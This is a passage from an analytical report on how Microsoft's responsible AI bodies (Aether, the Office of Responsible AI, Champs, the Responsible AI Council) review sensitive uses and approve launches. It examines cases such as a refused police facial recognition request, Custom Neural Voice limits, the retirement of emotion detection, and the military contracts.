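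These results suggest that radiologists found the drafts useful. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards worked, because a busy doctor might accept a draft without noticing a mistake. Microsoft's team also had people and software check the drafts for errors, such as not giving an injury's location, but Microsoft's 2025 report does not include the error rates.

Refusal is the most serious outcome for a project, though Microsoft describes it in different ways. In the training unit, reviewers "advised" teams not to proceed with some projects, while in the 2021 and 2023 documents, the company "declined" opportunities as a result of reviews. The difference may only reflect who is acting, since ORA can advise a sales team and Microsoft can then decline the customer. In the law enforcement case, the working group decided that Microsoft would not support the idea. Microsoft then explained its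 concerns about traffic stops and the agency decided not to pursue it, which is a softer outcome than a flat refusal.

A review can also lead to a new general rule, which may affect far more people than the original decision. One example is Microsoft's Limited Access policy for its more sensitive AI services. Customers have to apply, state what they want the service for and choose from a list of acceptable uses. Customers' own projects do not normally trigger a review, and the policy partly fills that gap, though it relies on customers being honest about their plans. Reviews also led Microsoft to publish Transparency Notes, which explain what an AI service can do, where it fails and when customers should use it.

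### Was this the California police case?

On 16 April 2019 Brad Smith told a Stanford University conference that Microsoft had recently rejected a request from a law enforcement agency in California. Claims Journal (2019) reported that the agency wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. Smith said that officers wanted to "run a face scan" whenever they stopped someone and check it against a database of suspects. Microsoft concluded that officers would hold innocent women and people from minorities for questioning more often than others, because developers had trained the technology mostly on pictures of white men.

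The refused use in the training unit is very probably the California case. Both accounts involve a law enforcement agency, traffic stops and a search for suspects, and Microsoft gave the same reason for refusing. In 2021 and 2023, Microsoft attributed the California decision to the sensitive uses review and called the proposed use "premature", a word that also appears in the training unit. But the training unit does not name the agency or the state, and Microsoft has not confirmed the connection.

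It is less clear whether the prison uses were part of the same request. Smith told the Stanford audience that Microsoft had agreed to supply facial recognition to an American prison, because the environment would be limited and the technology would improve safety inside. He gave this as a separate example, without linking it to the agency in California. Jessica Cussins Newman's study of Aether, published a year later, referred to a federal prison, which a Californian agency would not run. Microsoft later described the California customer as a local police department, which would not normally run a prison either. A county sheriff's office could fit the training unit's description better, since sheriffs in California often run both patrols and jails. Smith may have been talking about two customers, and the training unit may describe a third or combine details from several.

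The training unit's account also conflicts with Microsoft's dates. In the unit, a Champ and ORA investigate the request. But Microsoft wrote in 2021 that it had drawn a "redline" against this use of facial recognition on patrol as early as 2018, before it created ORA, and its 2025 report dates the Champs programme to 2020. If this was the California case, Microsoft must have retold an Aether decision using later names for the people and bodies involved. The account of the decision could still be accurate, but the case would be poor evidence that the later procedure worked as Microsoft describes.

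The refusal did not immediately lead to a ban on sales to the police. In December 2018 Microsoft promised to be open about the shortcomings of its facial recognition, but it did not rule out police customers. On 11 June 2020 Smith said that Microsoft would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had a national law "grounded in human rights". He spoke a day after Amazon announced its own restriction (Vanian, 2020, *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police from using its facial-recognition*). Microsoft says the review helped convince it that facial recognition needed new laws, but its competitors' decisions probably had more to do with the timing of the wider ban.

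### How many cases has Microsoft reviewed?

Since January 2021, Microsoft has published running totals of cases. The totals all start in 2019, so they leave out the cases that Aether considered before ORA took over.

| Source | Total since 2019 | Figure for a shorter period |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January 2021 | Over 200 | None, but Microsoft noted an increase after March 2020 |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Over 600 | Almost 150 from July 2022 to May 2023 |
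| Microsoft, May 2024 | Over 900 | 300 in 2023 |
| Microsoft, 2025 | No total in its account of the programme | Percentages only |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Over 1,900 | More than 450 from July 2025 to June 2026 |

The early increase came as customers and Microsoft teams looked for ways to use AI during the Covid-19 pandemic. ORA handled about 14 cases a month from mid-2022 to May 2023. The monthly average for all of 2023 was 25, so the number must have risen sharply later that year, when generative products were spreading through the company.

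Growth then seems to have slowed. The totals, which are rounded, imply roughly 30 to 40 cases a month from the 2024 report to June 2025, depending on when that report's count ended, and about 38 a month in the following year. The number of cases has not obviously kept pace with Microsoft's output of AI products. ORA may have turned common questions into standing rules, so that teams no longer need a review for each project, or teams may be reporting a smaller share of the projects that qualify.

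The figures are also difficult to compare. The 2021 and 2023 documents count reviews that Microsoft had "processed", while the 2024 report counts submissions it had received, which might include projects that ORA quickly decided were not sensitive. Several cases may also involve the same product, as with Custom Neural Voice, which was reviewed repeatedly.

According to the 2026 report, nearly 30% of the latest year's cases were custom systems for particular customers. About a fifth of these concerned healthcare and life sciences, and a tenth concerned financial services. Most of the other cases were presumably Microsoft's own products and internal projects. By contrast, the cases Horvitz described in 2018 were typically custom projects for companies.

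Microsoft appears never to have published how many cases it refused. Its accounts of the programme also omit how many went to the panel, how many received conditions and how often teams failed to meet them. Without these numbers, the total of 1,900 is evidence that employees use the procedure, but not that it often changes what Microsoft builds or sells. Even a count of refusals would need careful definition, because a salesperson might drop a project before reporting it if ORA seemed likely to object, and a customer might withdraw after hearing Microsoft's concerns, as the law enforcement agency did over traffic stops.

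## What must a product team do before launch, and who can say no?

Before launching an AI product, a Microsoft team must assess the harm the product might do, get that assessment approved, report any sensitive use to the Office of Responsible AI (ORA), and test the product against release targets. These duties come from the Responsible AI Standard. Microsoft published an edited copy of the 2022 version, which shows who must give many of the approvals. The approvers seem to come mostly from the product's own part of the company, and no rule in the published copy plainly gives ORA a general power to stop a launch.

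### What ORA does and where it sits

ORA writes the rules and runs the sensitive uses review. It also trains staff, helps customers and partners adopt similar practices, and works on public policy. According to Microsoft's training unit, ORA also defines which teams are responsible for what.

Putting these jobs in one office lets the staff who see the hardest cases turn them into rules and train colleagues to apply them. But it also puts ORA in an awkward position, because the office both checks Microsoft's products and helps the company make its case on AI law. Publicly admitting that a review had failed could weaken Microsoft's standing with the lawmakers it wants to persuade.

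Natasha Crampton, who has run ORA since 2019, is now Microsoft's Chief Responsible AI Officer. It is unclear whom she reports to. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, an undated article about AI projects in the company's IT department, ORA "reports into the Microsoft Board of Directors". Taken literally, that would put the office outside the ordinary management hierarchy. In its 2026 transparency report, Microsoft made the weaker claim that its responsible AI leaders "regularly engage" with the board through the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee.

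The weaker wording is more likely to be accurate, since it comes from a formal report and names the committee. It suggests that directors are briefed on progress and risks. Microsoft has not said that the directors approve products, or that Crampton can ask them to overrule an executive. ORA's contact with the committee partly answers Wendell Wallach's objection that internal processes like Aether had no independent channel to the board, but it is unclear whether ORA staff ever meet the directors without other executives present.

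### From Champs to the board

Responsible AI Champs work closest to the products and do this role in addition to their full-time jobs. The training unit describes the role as "informing decision-makers, instead of policing", so a Champ who thinks a feature is dangerous is supposed to tell someone with more authority.

That person might be a lead Champ or the division lead, who puts policy changes into practice across the division. Division leads support a corporate vice president (CVP), the senior executive accountable for responsible AI in that part of the business. CVPs from engineering, sales and other functions make up the Responsible AI Council. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, lead the council. The programme's leaders keep the board's committee informed.

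*Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, says the Council brings leaders together with research, engineering and policy teams to "confront difficult questions". By 2026 it was holding quarterly oversight meetings. ORA handled more than 450 sensitive use cases in the year to June 2026, or over 110 per meeting, so the Council can't be examining most of them in detail. It more likely sets priorities and deals with a few disputes that people lower down cannot settle.

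Responsible AI Champs, division leads and corporate vice presidents all work in the businesses whose products they judge. This gives the rules some powerful backers, since engineers tend to listen to the executive who runs their division. But an executive who also wants the product to ship is poorly placed to judge objections to it. The Office of Responsible AI is the main check from outside the division.

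The engineering group RAISE provided systems and tools to help developers follow ORA's rules. Microsoft said in 2021 that it had learned from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that new rules are hard to apply across a large company without supporting software. It planned a "paved road" of standard tools and practices, built on its Azure machine learning service and including Fairlearn and InterpretML. Microsoft did not describe RAISE as approving products, and it left the group out of its 2023 and 2026 descriptions of who oversees responsible AI. It may have renamed or reorganised RAISE by then.

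### The 2019 Standard and its pilot

Microsoft issued the first version of the Standard to employees in autumn 2019 and tried it in ten engineering groups and two customer-facing teams. The teams liked its examples of how AI could cause problems, but they sometimes struggled with its open-ended considerations and asked for concrete requirements and criteria. They also wanted more tools and templates, and a closer fit with how they already developed software.

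If a rule only requires engineers to consider fairness, they cannot tell when they have met it, and a reviewer has no clear grounds for refusing approval. Microsoft did not publish the first version, so it is hard to judge how vague it was.

A core group of more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers, engineers and other specialists wrote the second version, according to a Microsoft reference guide. They drew on internal studies of how product teams understood the proposed requirements and fitted them into their work. They also used academic research, and many items from a fairness checklist that researchers had designed with AI practitioners became requirements. Other studies had found that designers could be wrong about which explanations people would understand, so the group required teams to test this.

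Employees saw a preview of the new version in January 2021, but Microsoft did not publish it until June 2022, more than two and a half years after the first.

### The 2022 Standard as a launch procedure

The new version was much closer to what the pilot teams had asked for. Microsoft (2022) announced that it had broken each AI principle into goals, and each goal into requirements that teams must carry out. Accountability, for example, became goals such as impact assessment, data governance and human oversight. The *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which Microsoft (2022) edited for outside readers, has 17 goals. Nine apply to every AI system, and the rest apply depending on what the system does or whether another company policy covers it.

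Under goal A1, a team must complete an Impact Assessment early in development, typically while defining what the product is for. On the form, which Microsoft (2022) also published, the team gives the planned release dates, the countries where people will use the system and its intended uses. For each use, the team lists who could benefit and who could be harmed. The team also describes the system's limits, likely failures and possible misuses.

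On the form, the team rates how complex the system's task is. In the highest category, people would struggle to agree on the best answer, and there may be no clearly wrong one. The example is a system that writes prose in response to a user's prompts, so ORA was already treating text generation as unusually hard to judge by June 2022.

Microsoft's (2022) guide to the form works through an invented case in which a hospital uses software to predict how long surgery patients will stay, so that it can allocate beds and schedule nurses. The team starts by listing possible uses, including ones it does not want. An insurer might refuse to pay for a longer stay than the software predicted, or staff might turn patients away because the software predicted a full ward.

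The team then looks for people the system could harm even when used as intended. Patients on low incomes may have had short hospital stays in the past for financial reasons. Software that learned from their records could predict short stays for similar patients and make it harder for them to get a bed. The team plans to compare the system's performance for this group and for others, and to redesign the system if it finds a disparity. A programmer could easily miss this harm, so the exercise seems useful, but its value depends on the team's imagination and candour.

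Goal A2 covers systems that could have significant adverse impacts. The team checks its list of uses against ORA's restricted uses and the three criteria for a sensitive use. It must then follow the rules for any restricted use and the requirements from any sensitive uses review. In the hospital case, the team decided all its listed uses were sensitive.

The team also sets Responsible Release Criteria, which are targets for the finished system. For speech recognition, these might include a minimum accuracy for every demographic group and a maximum gap between groups. The team tests the system and records the results before release. It must also plan for failures that nobody predicted, which includes working out how long it would take to turn off a feature or withdraw an update everywhere. If the product is a platform that other companies will build on, the team has to publish a Transparency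 Note.

Teams have to repeat some of this work after the first release:

| Duty | First time | Repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the Impact Assessment (A1) | Early in development | At least once a year, when adding an intended use, and before each new release stage |
| Secure the required approvals (A1) | Before development starts | No explicit rule |
| Check for sensitive and restricted uses (A2) | During the Impact Assessment | At least once a year |
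| Run tests marked for ongoing evaluation | Before release | As often as the team decides is necessary |

Before moving to a new release stage, such as from a limited preview to a general launch, a team has to "update and review" its Impact Assessment. Microsoft may intend this to include fresh approval, but the Standard does not explicitly require it. Read literally, the only general approval it requires comes before development, when reviewers have a plan but nobody knows how the finished product will behave. This is a particular weakness for generative models, because many of their faults emerge only in testing.

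### Who approves the Impact Assessment?

Teams must get approval from "the reviewers identified according to your organization's compliance process". "Organization" seems to mean a unit within Microsoft, since the company elsewhere uses the word for the parts of a division. Each unit can apparently choose its own approvers. The Standard does not specify the reviewers' job titles, set a minimum number of reviewers or require any of them to come from outside the division.

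The team names its reviewers at the start of the form. "At minimum", the PM, presumably the product or program manager, should verify that the assessment is complete. This is a weak check, because that person usually wants the product to launch. Units can require further approvals, and the form reminds teams to get them all.

Even a signature from someone more independent might not mean much. Each reviewer confirms a printed statement that the document "benefitted from collaborative work and different expertise within the team", which could be true even if the product is dangerous. The guide is stricter and tells teams to make sure that the named reviewers have "reviewed and approved" the assessment, but it does not explain when they should refuse.

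In the IT department, for example, a team registers its project in a mandatory online tool and identifies the Champ who should review it. Some answers, such as a plan to publish the project outside Microsoft, trigger further requirements. Before launch, the team completes a more thorough release assessment covering the system's data, possible harms and safeguards. Experts from ORA, security, privacy and other teams review projects that involve sensitive uses or generative AI. A project is ready to go live once it has cleared all the requirements and reviews.

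This process can block a launch, and it involves people from outside the division in the riskier cases. But Microsoft's article appears to describe a later period than the 2022 Standard, and the IT department mostly builds tools for Microsoft's own staff, such as one that helps employees find a particular dish at campus restaurants. Microsoft wouldn't lose a market if that tool launched a month late, so the department's reviewers probably find it easier to say no than reviewers in a division competing with Google.

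### Can ORA block a launch alone?

The Office of Responsible AI (ORA) can probably say no to a launch in some sensitive cases, but the published Standard does not give it a general veto. If a product triggers none of the sensitive use criteria and involves no restricted use, the 2022 rules do not require ORA's approval.

ORA's power is clearest in requirement RS3.4, which applies when a sensitive use needs stricter quality checks than the system's ordinary uses. If the system cannot meet the release criteria for that use, ORA "will review the results and decide how to proceed", which presumably includes deciding not to proceed. But teams must also document any changes to the criteria under the same requirement, so ORA could also decide to relax them.

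Teams also have to follow the requirements that ORA sets in a sensitive uses review, which Microsoft described in 2023 as conditions for a project to move forward. A condition that the team cannot meet should have the same effect as a refusal, provided it is specific, such as a requirement that a feature be off by default. If the condition is only that users get "appropriate" warnings, the team can argue for a long time about whether it has met it.

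For other problems, ORA's role is weaker. If a product misses its criteria for human oversight, or if people cannot interpret its output well enough to make decisions with it, the team must consult its reviewers and, for a sensitive use, ORA. They then write a plan for "how the gap will be managed until it can be closed". These rules do not bar the team from launching before the gap is closed.

The fairness rules are similarly flexible. If a speech recognition system works worse for one group, the team must reconsider the design and document any justifiable reasons for the remaining gap, such as background noise. It must then tell customers about the gap. This helps customers decide whether to buy the system, but the people who suffer from its mistakes may never see the warning.

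Teams also define their own release criteria, so a team short of time could set easy targets and meet them all. A good reviewer might object, but the Standard does not explicitly require anyone to approve the targets.

Microsoft described another check in its 2023 paper. After a joint board with OpenAI reviewed one of the most capable models, Microsoft separately reviewed the product that used it, to check for "effective and appropriate mitigations prior to release". This review seems closer to a launch approval than anything in the Standard, but Microsoft did not name the reviewers or say who could fail a product.

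### Disagreements and exceptions

Under requirement RS3.9, teams must escalate unresolved issues about the Standard to ORA. This could happen if a Champ thinks a chatbot needs another month of testing and the product manager disagrees. The published rules do not specify whether ORA's answer is binding, or what happens if the product manager rejects it.

According to the training unit, the Senior Leadership Team makes the final decision on the hardest matters. The unit does not mention the Responsible AI Council, so it may describe an older arrangement. In 2023 Microsoft wrote that its governance system let it "convene leadership to make tough calls", and described the Council as a vital part of that system. A serious dispute with ORA would therefore probably go through the division lead and CVP to the Council, and Nadella could presumably overrule any of them.

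It may matter more whether the launch waits while the reviewer and product team argue. If it does, even a reviewer with little formal power can give the team a reason to compromise, because delay is expensive. Otherwise, the reviewer may win the argument only after thousands of people have used the product. The published Standard has no rule on whether the launch must wait.

It has no procedure for waiving a requirement either, but some of its provisions can have a similar effect. Teams have to take certain design steps only "when possible", and they can mark some goals as not applicable if they explain why. A plan to fix a problem after launch is also effectively an exception.

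The internal rules may be clearer than the public copy. Microsoft removed internal links, references and examples from that copy, any of which might have led to a list of approvers or a waiver form. It did not mention removing requirements. The compliance processes of individual units are also missing, and they would be the most likely place for a rule about urgent launches.

An employee who sees a team skip a step can report it. Microsoft updated its whistleblower policy and process in the year before its 2026 report, partly to cover concerns about AI. In describing the change, Microsoft does not say how many employees have raised such concerns or whether any launch was stopped as a result.

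### What gives an ethics board real power?

Researchers disagree on whether an ethics body has to approve projects. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), a collection of governance and engineering practices, describes an AI ethics committee as setting up decision procedures and approving and monitoring projects. Aether does not fully fit that description because it only advises. ORA fits better, though its power to approve projects is uncertain. But the catalogue also describes such a committee as giving project teams "feedback and guidance", so the confusion between advice and approval is not unique to Microsoft.

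Schuett and colleagues are more pessimistic about bodies inside a company. Internal boards can more easily get information and understand how the company works, but senior managers can disband them, and their members have less protection if they argue for unpopular measures. Making an internal board's decisions legally binding is very difficult, perhaps impossible. An outside board can sign a contract with the company, as Meta's Oversight Board does in effect, although the company could still break it and accept the legal consequences.

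ORA is a permanent office rather than a board, but the same limits apply. No court would force Microsoft to obey a department that Microsoft created. Security staff also lack legal power over their company, but they can often stop a release because managers have told engineers that nothing ships without security's approval. ORA could have the same power if executives consistently backed it, but they could withdraw their support without telling anyone outside the company.

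An override rule would make such a reversal harder to hide. Schuett and colleagues argue that if a board's decisions are binding, the company needs to specify whether and under what conditions it can override them. In their example, the company's directors can override a decision only with the same voting majority as the ethics board. Microsoft could adopt something simpler, such as requiring a named executive to record the reasons for rejecting ORA's advice. The published Standard contains no such rule.

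A body without binding powers can still put pressure on a company by publishing its decisions, or its members can threaten to resign. Employees and shareholders can also protest. ORA makes little visible use of publicity, since Microsoft publishes only selected cases and rarely names the customers. Resigning from Microsoft would be harder for Champs than leaving a part-time seat on an outside board, because they would be giving up a career. A Champ could leave the role and stay at the company, but few people would notice.

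Independence also depends on money and job security. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use funding to influence a board, and note that Meta funds its board several years in advance through a trust. They also recommend that a company be unable to remove members because of their decisions. Microsoft has described no comparable protection for ORA's budget or for Champs. Managers nominate the Champs and presumably also influence their pay and promotion.

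The paper's advice on workload is more favourable to Microsoft. It suggests that a board with more cases needs more members, and counts 20 on Aether. That would be too few for hundreds of cases a year, which supports the decision to move the review to ORA. Champs also give ORA contacts inside product teams, which should help it learn about problems that managers would rather not report.

A review body can also make product teams less careful if they assume somebody else will catch their mistakes. Microsoft's rules reduce this risk by making the team complete the Impact Assessment and run most of the tests itself. But reviewers then rely on what the team tells them, and Schuett and colleagues warn that such information may be incomplete or misleading. They recommend comparing several sources and expect internal auditors to be among the most objective. The 2022 Standard does not require an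 internal audit before launch.

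## When did these bodies change a decision, and when did they not?

Microsoft's AI ethics bodies most clearly affected particular sales and product features. The company restricted its voice-imitation software after a sensitive uses review, and withdrew a tool that claimed to detect emotions while bringing its products into line with the second Responsible AI Standard. It probably also took Aether's advice when it refused to help a government watch its capital city. Aether and the Office of Responsible AI had little visible effect on two military contracts, an investment in a facial recognition company, the dismissal of a team of AI ethicists, or an image generator that an employee wanted Microsoft to withdraw. In most of those disputes, however, there is no evidence that anyone consulted them.

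### Cameras in a capital city

Brad Smith mentioned another refusal in the April 2019 Stanford talk where he described the California police request. Microsoft had declined a deal to install facial recognition on cameras throughout a capital city, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Turned Down Facial-Recognition Sales on Human Rights Concerns* (2019). Biometric Update reported that Freedom House, a non-profit that rates political rights around the world, considered the country not free. Smith said the project would have affected freedom of assembly. A government that can identify everyone at a protest can punish them afterwards, so people may stay at home.

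It is unclear who inside Microsoft examined the request, as ORA did not exist yet. Aether is the most likely adviser, because Smith had written the previous July that its input helped Microsoft decide to turn down some facial recognition customers. The company may have had this case in mind when it chose a public camera system as an example of a sensitive use.

The refusal probably happened. Smith was Microsoft's president, and he shared the stage with Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights. But he was also calling for governments to regulate the technology, and a story about a dangerous customer helped his argument. Claims Journal reported that Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, declined to name the customers the company had turned down, so outsiders can't check how far the talks had gone or how much the contract was worth.

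Microsoft might have reached the same decision without an ethics committee. Helping an authoritarian government track people across its capital could have lost the company more business elsewhere than the contract would have brought in, and a cautious lawyer might have refused for that reason alone.

### Limits on Custom Neural Voice

Custom Neural Voice, the voice-imitation service, was a harder case because Microsoft wanted to sell it and many of its uses were harmless. Microsoft previewed it in September 2019 and released it more widely in February 2021 (Liao, 2021, *Build a natural custom voice for your brand*). The telephone company AT&T, an early customer, used it to let an animated Bugs Bunny talk to visitors in a Dallas shop. An actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines, and the software learned from them to produce new sentences in the character's voice.

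Microsoft took several steps to stop fraudsters from trying the same thing with someone else's voice. Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* explained that "general availability" did not mean the general public could use the product. Customers had to apply, and Microsoft reviewed each proposed use. Its contract required customers to get the voice actor's consent and to make clear to listeners that the voice was synthetic.

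The actor also had to record a statement acknowledging that the customer was making a synthetic voice. Microsoft's software compared this statement with the other recordings, and the customer could not start creating the voice unless they matched. This check would stop someone who had only collected a person's speeches from the internet. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech* also bans customers from imitating politicians and government officials, "even with their consent".

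In 2022 Microsoft credited these limits to its responsible AI programme, including the sensitive uses review. Eric Boyd, who ran the company's Azure AI platform, had earlier said that Microsoft also carried out studies and consulted ethicists and the voice acting industry. The product group also had its own responsible AI lead, Sarah Bird. Microsoft did not say who made the final decision or what the product team would have done without the review.

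The evidence that the product changed is still strong, since customers had to sign the contracts and fill in the forms. There is less evidence about how strictly Microsoft applied the rules. Its announcements do not include the number of applicants it rejected or customers it caught breaking the terms.

Microsoft may also have lost less business to the limits than it seems. The customers it advertised, including AT&T, the insurer Progressive and the language-learning company Duolingo, wanted distinctive voices for their own brands and could easily get an actor's consent. Microsoft mostly gave up customers who wanted to copy a voice quickly or without permission. That was a real loss for a company that sells cloud services in large volumes, but the review did not stop the product or keep it from its most attractive buyers.

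### Emotion detection and facial recognition in 2022

On 21 June 2022 Microsoft restricted Azure Face, a service that customers' software was already using to analyse photographs. Some of its features were meant to infer a person's emotional state, gender and age, and whether they were smiling or wearing makeup. Microsoft stopped offering these features to new customers that day and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them.

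Microsoft gave several reasons for dropping emotion detection. Experts did not agree on what an emotion was, and the same facial expression could mean different things in different countries or situations. The feature also raised privacy concerns. If anyone could use software that guessed a person's emotions, gender or age, some customers might use it to stereotype people or unfairly deny them services.

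Microsoft also restricted facial recognition but continued to sell it. Its Limited Access policy applied to new customers at once, while existing customers had a year to get approval or lose access. Microsoft limited the service to partners and "managed" customers, who work with its account teams. In a later version of the rules, it also refused requests to become a managed customer. Anyone could still use software that only found a face in a picture or checked whether the picture was blurred.

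These changes are well documented, with exact dates and terms, and customers would have noticed if Microsoft had not carried them out. But Microsoft did not withdraw from emotion detection completely. It kept the retired features for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI, an app for blind people. Emotional AI's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the company had ruled out only "open-ended API access", meaning a general service that any customer's software could call. Microsoft said it would examine other systems that claimed to infer emotions, and that the sensitive uses review would provide "nuanced guidance" on important cases, so it evidently expected that some might be acceptable.

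ORA's rules seem to have influenced this decision. Microsoft announced the changes as part of bringing Azure Face into line with the second Responsible AI Standard. The Standard's "Fit for Purpose" goal requires teams to show that a system is a valid solution to the problem it is meant to solve. A tool for reading emotions would be hard to justify under that requirement because experts dispute whether faces reveal emotions reliably.

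It is hard to separate the effect of the Standard from the events that shaped it. Microsoft wrote that problems with its products had both "informed the development" of the rules and demonstrated their impact. In March 2020, for example, an academic study found that speech recognition software from across the industry made nearly twice as many errors for some Black speakers as for white ones. The study led Microsoft to conclude that its own tests had not covered enough kinds of speech. The company hired a sociolinguist and later wrote the approach into the Standard, which helped other teams avoid the same problem.

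### The JEDI and HoloLens contracts

In October 2018 an anonymous group of Microsoft employees published a letter asking the company not to bid for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, a $10 billion project to provide cloud computing to the US Department of Defense. The employees wrote that they had not joined Microsoft "with the intent of ending lives and enhancing lethality", according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. Microsoft told Computer Weekly that it could not verify who had written the letter, but Medium, which published it, confirmed to The Hill that the writers worked at Microsoft.

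The group saw Aether as a possible check on the company. Packt Hub reported that they asked for clear ethical guidelines and wanted Aether to review Microsoft's cloud services and its "edge" products, which process data close to where a customer collects it. They also noted that Microsoft still had its contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement despite employees' objections. They were following the example of Google's workers, thousands of whom had protested against military projects and forced the company to respond.

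Microsoft submitted its bid on 12 October, the day of the deadline. Smith and Nadella then discussed military work at a monthly staff meeting, and on 26 October Smith published their position in *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that the company had "readily decided this summer" to pursue the contract because of its long support for the Defense Department. He argued that people who defended the country deserved its best technology, and that a company that refused to supply it would have less influence over how the armed forces used AI. Employees who objected could look for a job on another team with the company's help.

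Smith did not mention Aether in this reply, although he had publicly credited its advice on facial recognition three months earlier. He also did not respond to the request for a review. The company's leaders had apparently made the decision months before the letter appeared, and Smith justified it by citing patriotism and Microsoft's business history. Aether may have advised them privately that summer, but no public evidence shows that it did.

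The committee had some influence on military work. It helped write the internal policy on Defense Department contracts, and that policy could have affected what the company agreed to build, even if Aether had no say in whether to bid.

Microsoft won the JEDI contract in 2019, but a legal challenge delayed the work and the Pentagon cancelled the project in 2021. The cancellation was not a victory for the employees, because Microsoft said its investments for JEDI would make it an even stronger competitor for future defence contracts.

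Employees protested again in February 2019, this time against a contract Microsoft had already won. The previous November, the US Army had awarded the company $479 million to develop the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). Microsoft planned to base it on HoloLens, a headset that overlays computer images on what the wearer sees. The contract's stated aims included giving soldiers "increased lethality, mobility, and situational awareness". Axios' *Microsoft workers again upset about US military work* (2019) published the employees' letter in full and reported that more than 50 people were behind it.

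Microsoft employees who objected to the contract demanded that the company cancel it, stop developing weapons and publish a policy to that effect, and appoint an independent outside board with the power to enforce the policy. They dismissed Aether as "opaque to Microsoft workers, and clearly not robust enough to prevent weapons development". They also rejected Smith's offer to help objectors change jobs. Many HoloLens engineers had thought they were making a tool for architects or surgeons, and could not have avoided military work they did not know about.

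Microsoft replied that it was "committed to providing our technology" to the Defense Department, including the Army under this contract, which it kept. It promised to stay active in public debates about AI and the military, but did not mention a review by Aether or agree to the outside board.

The letter is good evidence that some employees could not see what Aether did, but weaker evidence of how the committee handled IVAS. They inferred that Aether was weak because Microsoft had taken the contract, and gave no sign of knowing whether Aether had considered the project, approved it or advised against it. Gizmodo described Aether as a group of top executives rather than independent reviewers, which is right about the lack of independence but leaves out Aether's working groups.

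It is also uncertain whether the contracts fell within Aether's remit. Aether dealt with AI, while JEDI mainly involved cloud computing and IVAS began with a headset. But a system designed to make soldiers more lethal would seem to meet the physical injury criterion for a sensitive use if it included AI. If Aether did not examine IVAS, Microsoft was defining the committee's responsibilities very narrowly. If Aether did examine it, the company either rejected the committee's advice or was advised that the project could go ahead.

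### The investment in AnyVision

In 2019, Microsoft's venture capital arm, M12, joined a $74 million funding round for AnyVision, an Israeli facial recognition company. Press reports then alleged that Israel was using the company's software for mass surveillance of Palestinians in the West Bank. Microsoft had published facial recognition principles in 2018 and had a facial recognition pledge for companies it invested in, so critics accused it of funding others to do what it had promised not to do itself.

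Microsoft did not publicly refer the dispute to Aether or ORA. Late in 2019 it hired a team of lawyers led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. They found that the Israeli military used AnyVision's technology at checkpoints, but that the available evidence did not support the claim that it powered a mass surveillance programme. They could not substantiate a breach of the pledge. Microsoft decided to sell its stake anyway (O'Brien, 2020, *Microsoft divests from Israeli facial-recognition startup*, Associated Press).

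The companies announced the decision on 27 March 2020 in M12's *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020). Microsoft explained that a minority investor cannot supervise a company's use of sensitive technology as closely as it can supervise its own, so it would stop making minority investments in companies that sold facial recognition. The new policy covered more than the one disputed shareholding, and suggests that Microsoft thought the pledge was too hard to enforce.

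*Microsoft divests from the Israeli occupation*, by the American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), instead attributes the company's action to a campaign by several organisations. AFSC, a Quaker group that took part, organised an appeal by investors, including large institutions, and raised the issue at Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting in December.

AFSC had an interest in claiming a victory, but the sequence of events supports its account. Microsoft hired the lawyers after the allegations became public, and sold its stake even though the lawyers had not substantiated the most serious charge. Microsoft's concern about minority investments was sensible, but it would have been just as valid before the company bought the shares. Outside pressure probably forced Microsoft to reconsider, and the audit gave it a further reason to sell.

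ORA may have advised on the sale or the new investment rule, but neither company credited it. The case also showed a gap in the formal procedure, because buying a stake in another company would not obviously trigger a sensitive uses review.

### The Ethics and Society team

On 6 March 2023, about a month after Microsoft launched Bing Chat, the company told the remaining members of its Ethics and Society team that it was cutting their jobs. The team was separate from Aether and ORA. Its engineers, designers and philosophers worked with product groups to turn general principles into design decisions, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. The tools they created included Judgment Call, a role-playing game in which designers imagined how a product might harm people.

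The team had about 30 members in 2020, but a reorganisation in October 2022 cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, explained the change. He said the pressure from Kevin Scott and Satya Nadella was "very very high" to get OpenAI's latest models "into customers hands at a very high speed". An employee asked him to reconsider because of the harm Microsoft's products could do to society. Montgomery said he probably would not, because the pressure would remain the same.

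Scott also co-led the Responsible AI Council. If Montgomery described the pressure accurately, an executive responsible for overseeing AI risks was also demanding faster launches. Scott may still have taken the risks seriously, since the head of any engineering organisation has to weigh safety against speed. But ORA would have struggled to appeal to the council over a launch that both he and Nadella wanted to hurry.

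Montgomery told the team that it was "evolving" and that its work would move into individual product groups. When Microsoft dismissed the last members five months later, it similarly said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people in ORA and in product teams accountable for applying its principles. Platformer counted three other groups at Microsoft still working on AI risks.

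This defence has some merit, because an ethicist who works with engineers every day may have more influence than one in a small central team. Microsoft relied on the same idea when it appointed Champs. But former team members saw a practical difference between their job and ORA's. One said that product staff looked at ORA's principles and did not know how to apply them. Microsoft kept the office that wrote the rules but dismissed a group that helped designers interpret them, while it was rapidly adding a new kind of AI to its products.

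A dispute over Bing Image Creator provides some evidence of the Ethics and Society team's influence. Microsoft introduced the tool in a few countries in October 2022. It used OpenAI's DALL-E model to create pictures from text. The team found that a prompt containing only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, could produce pictures "almost impossible to differentiate" from the artist's own. They warned in a memo that this could hurt artists' incomes and Microsoft's reputation. They suggested blocking the names of living artists, or creating a marketplace that would offer an artist's work to anyone who searched for their name.

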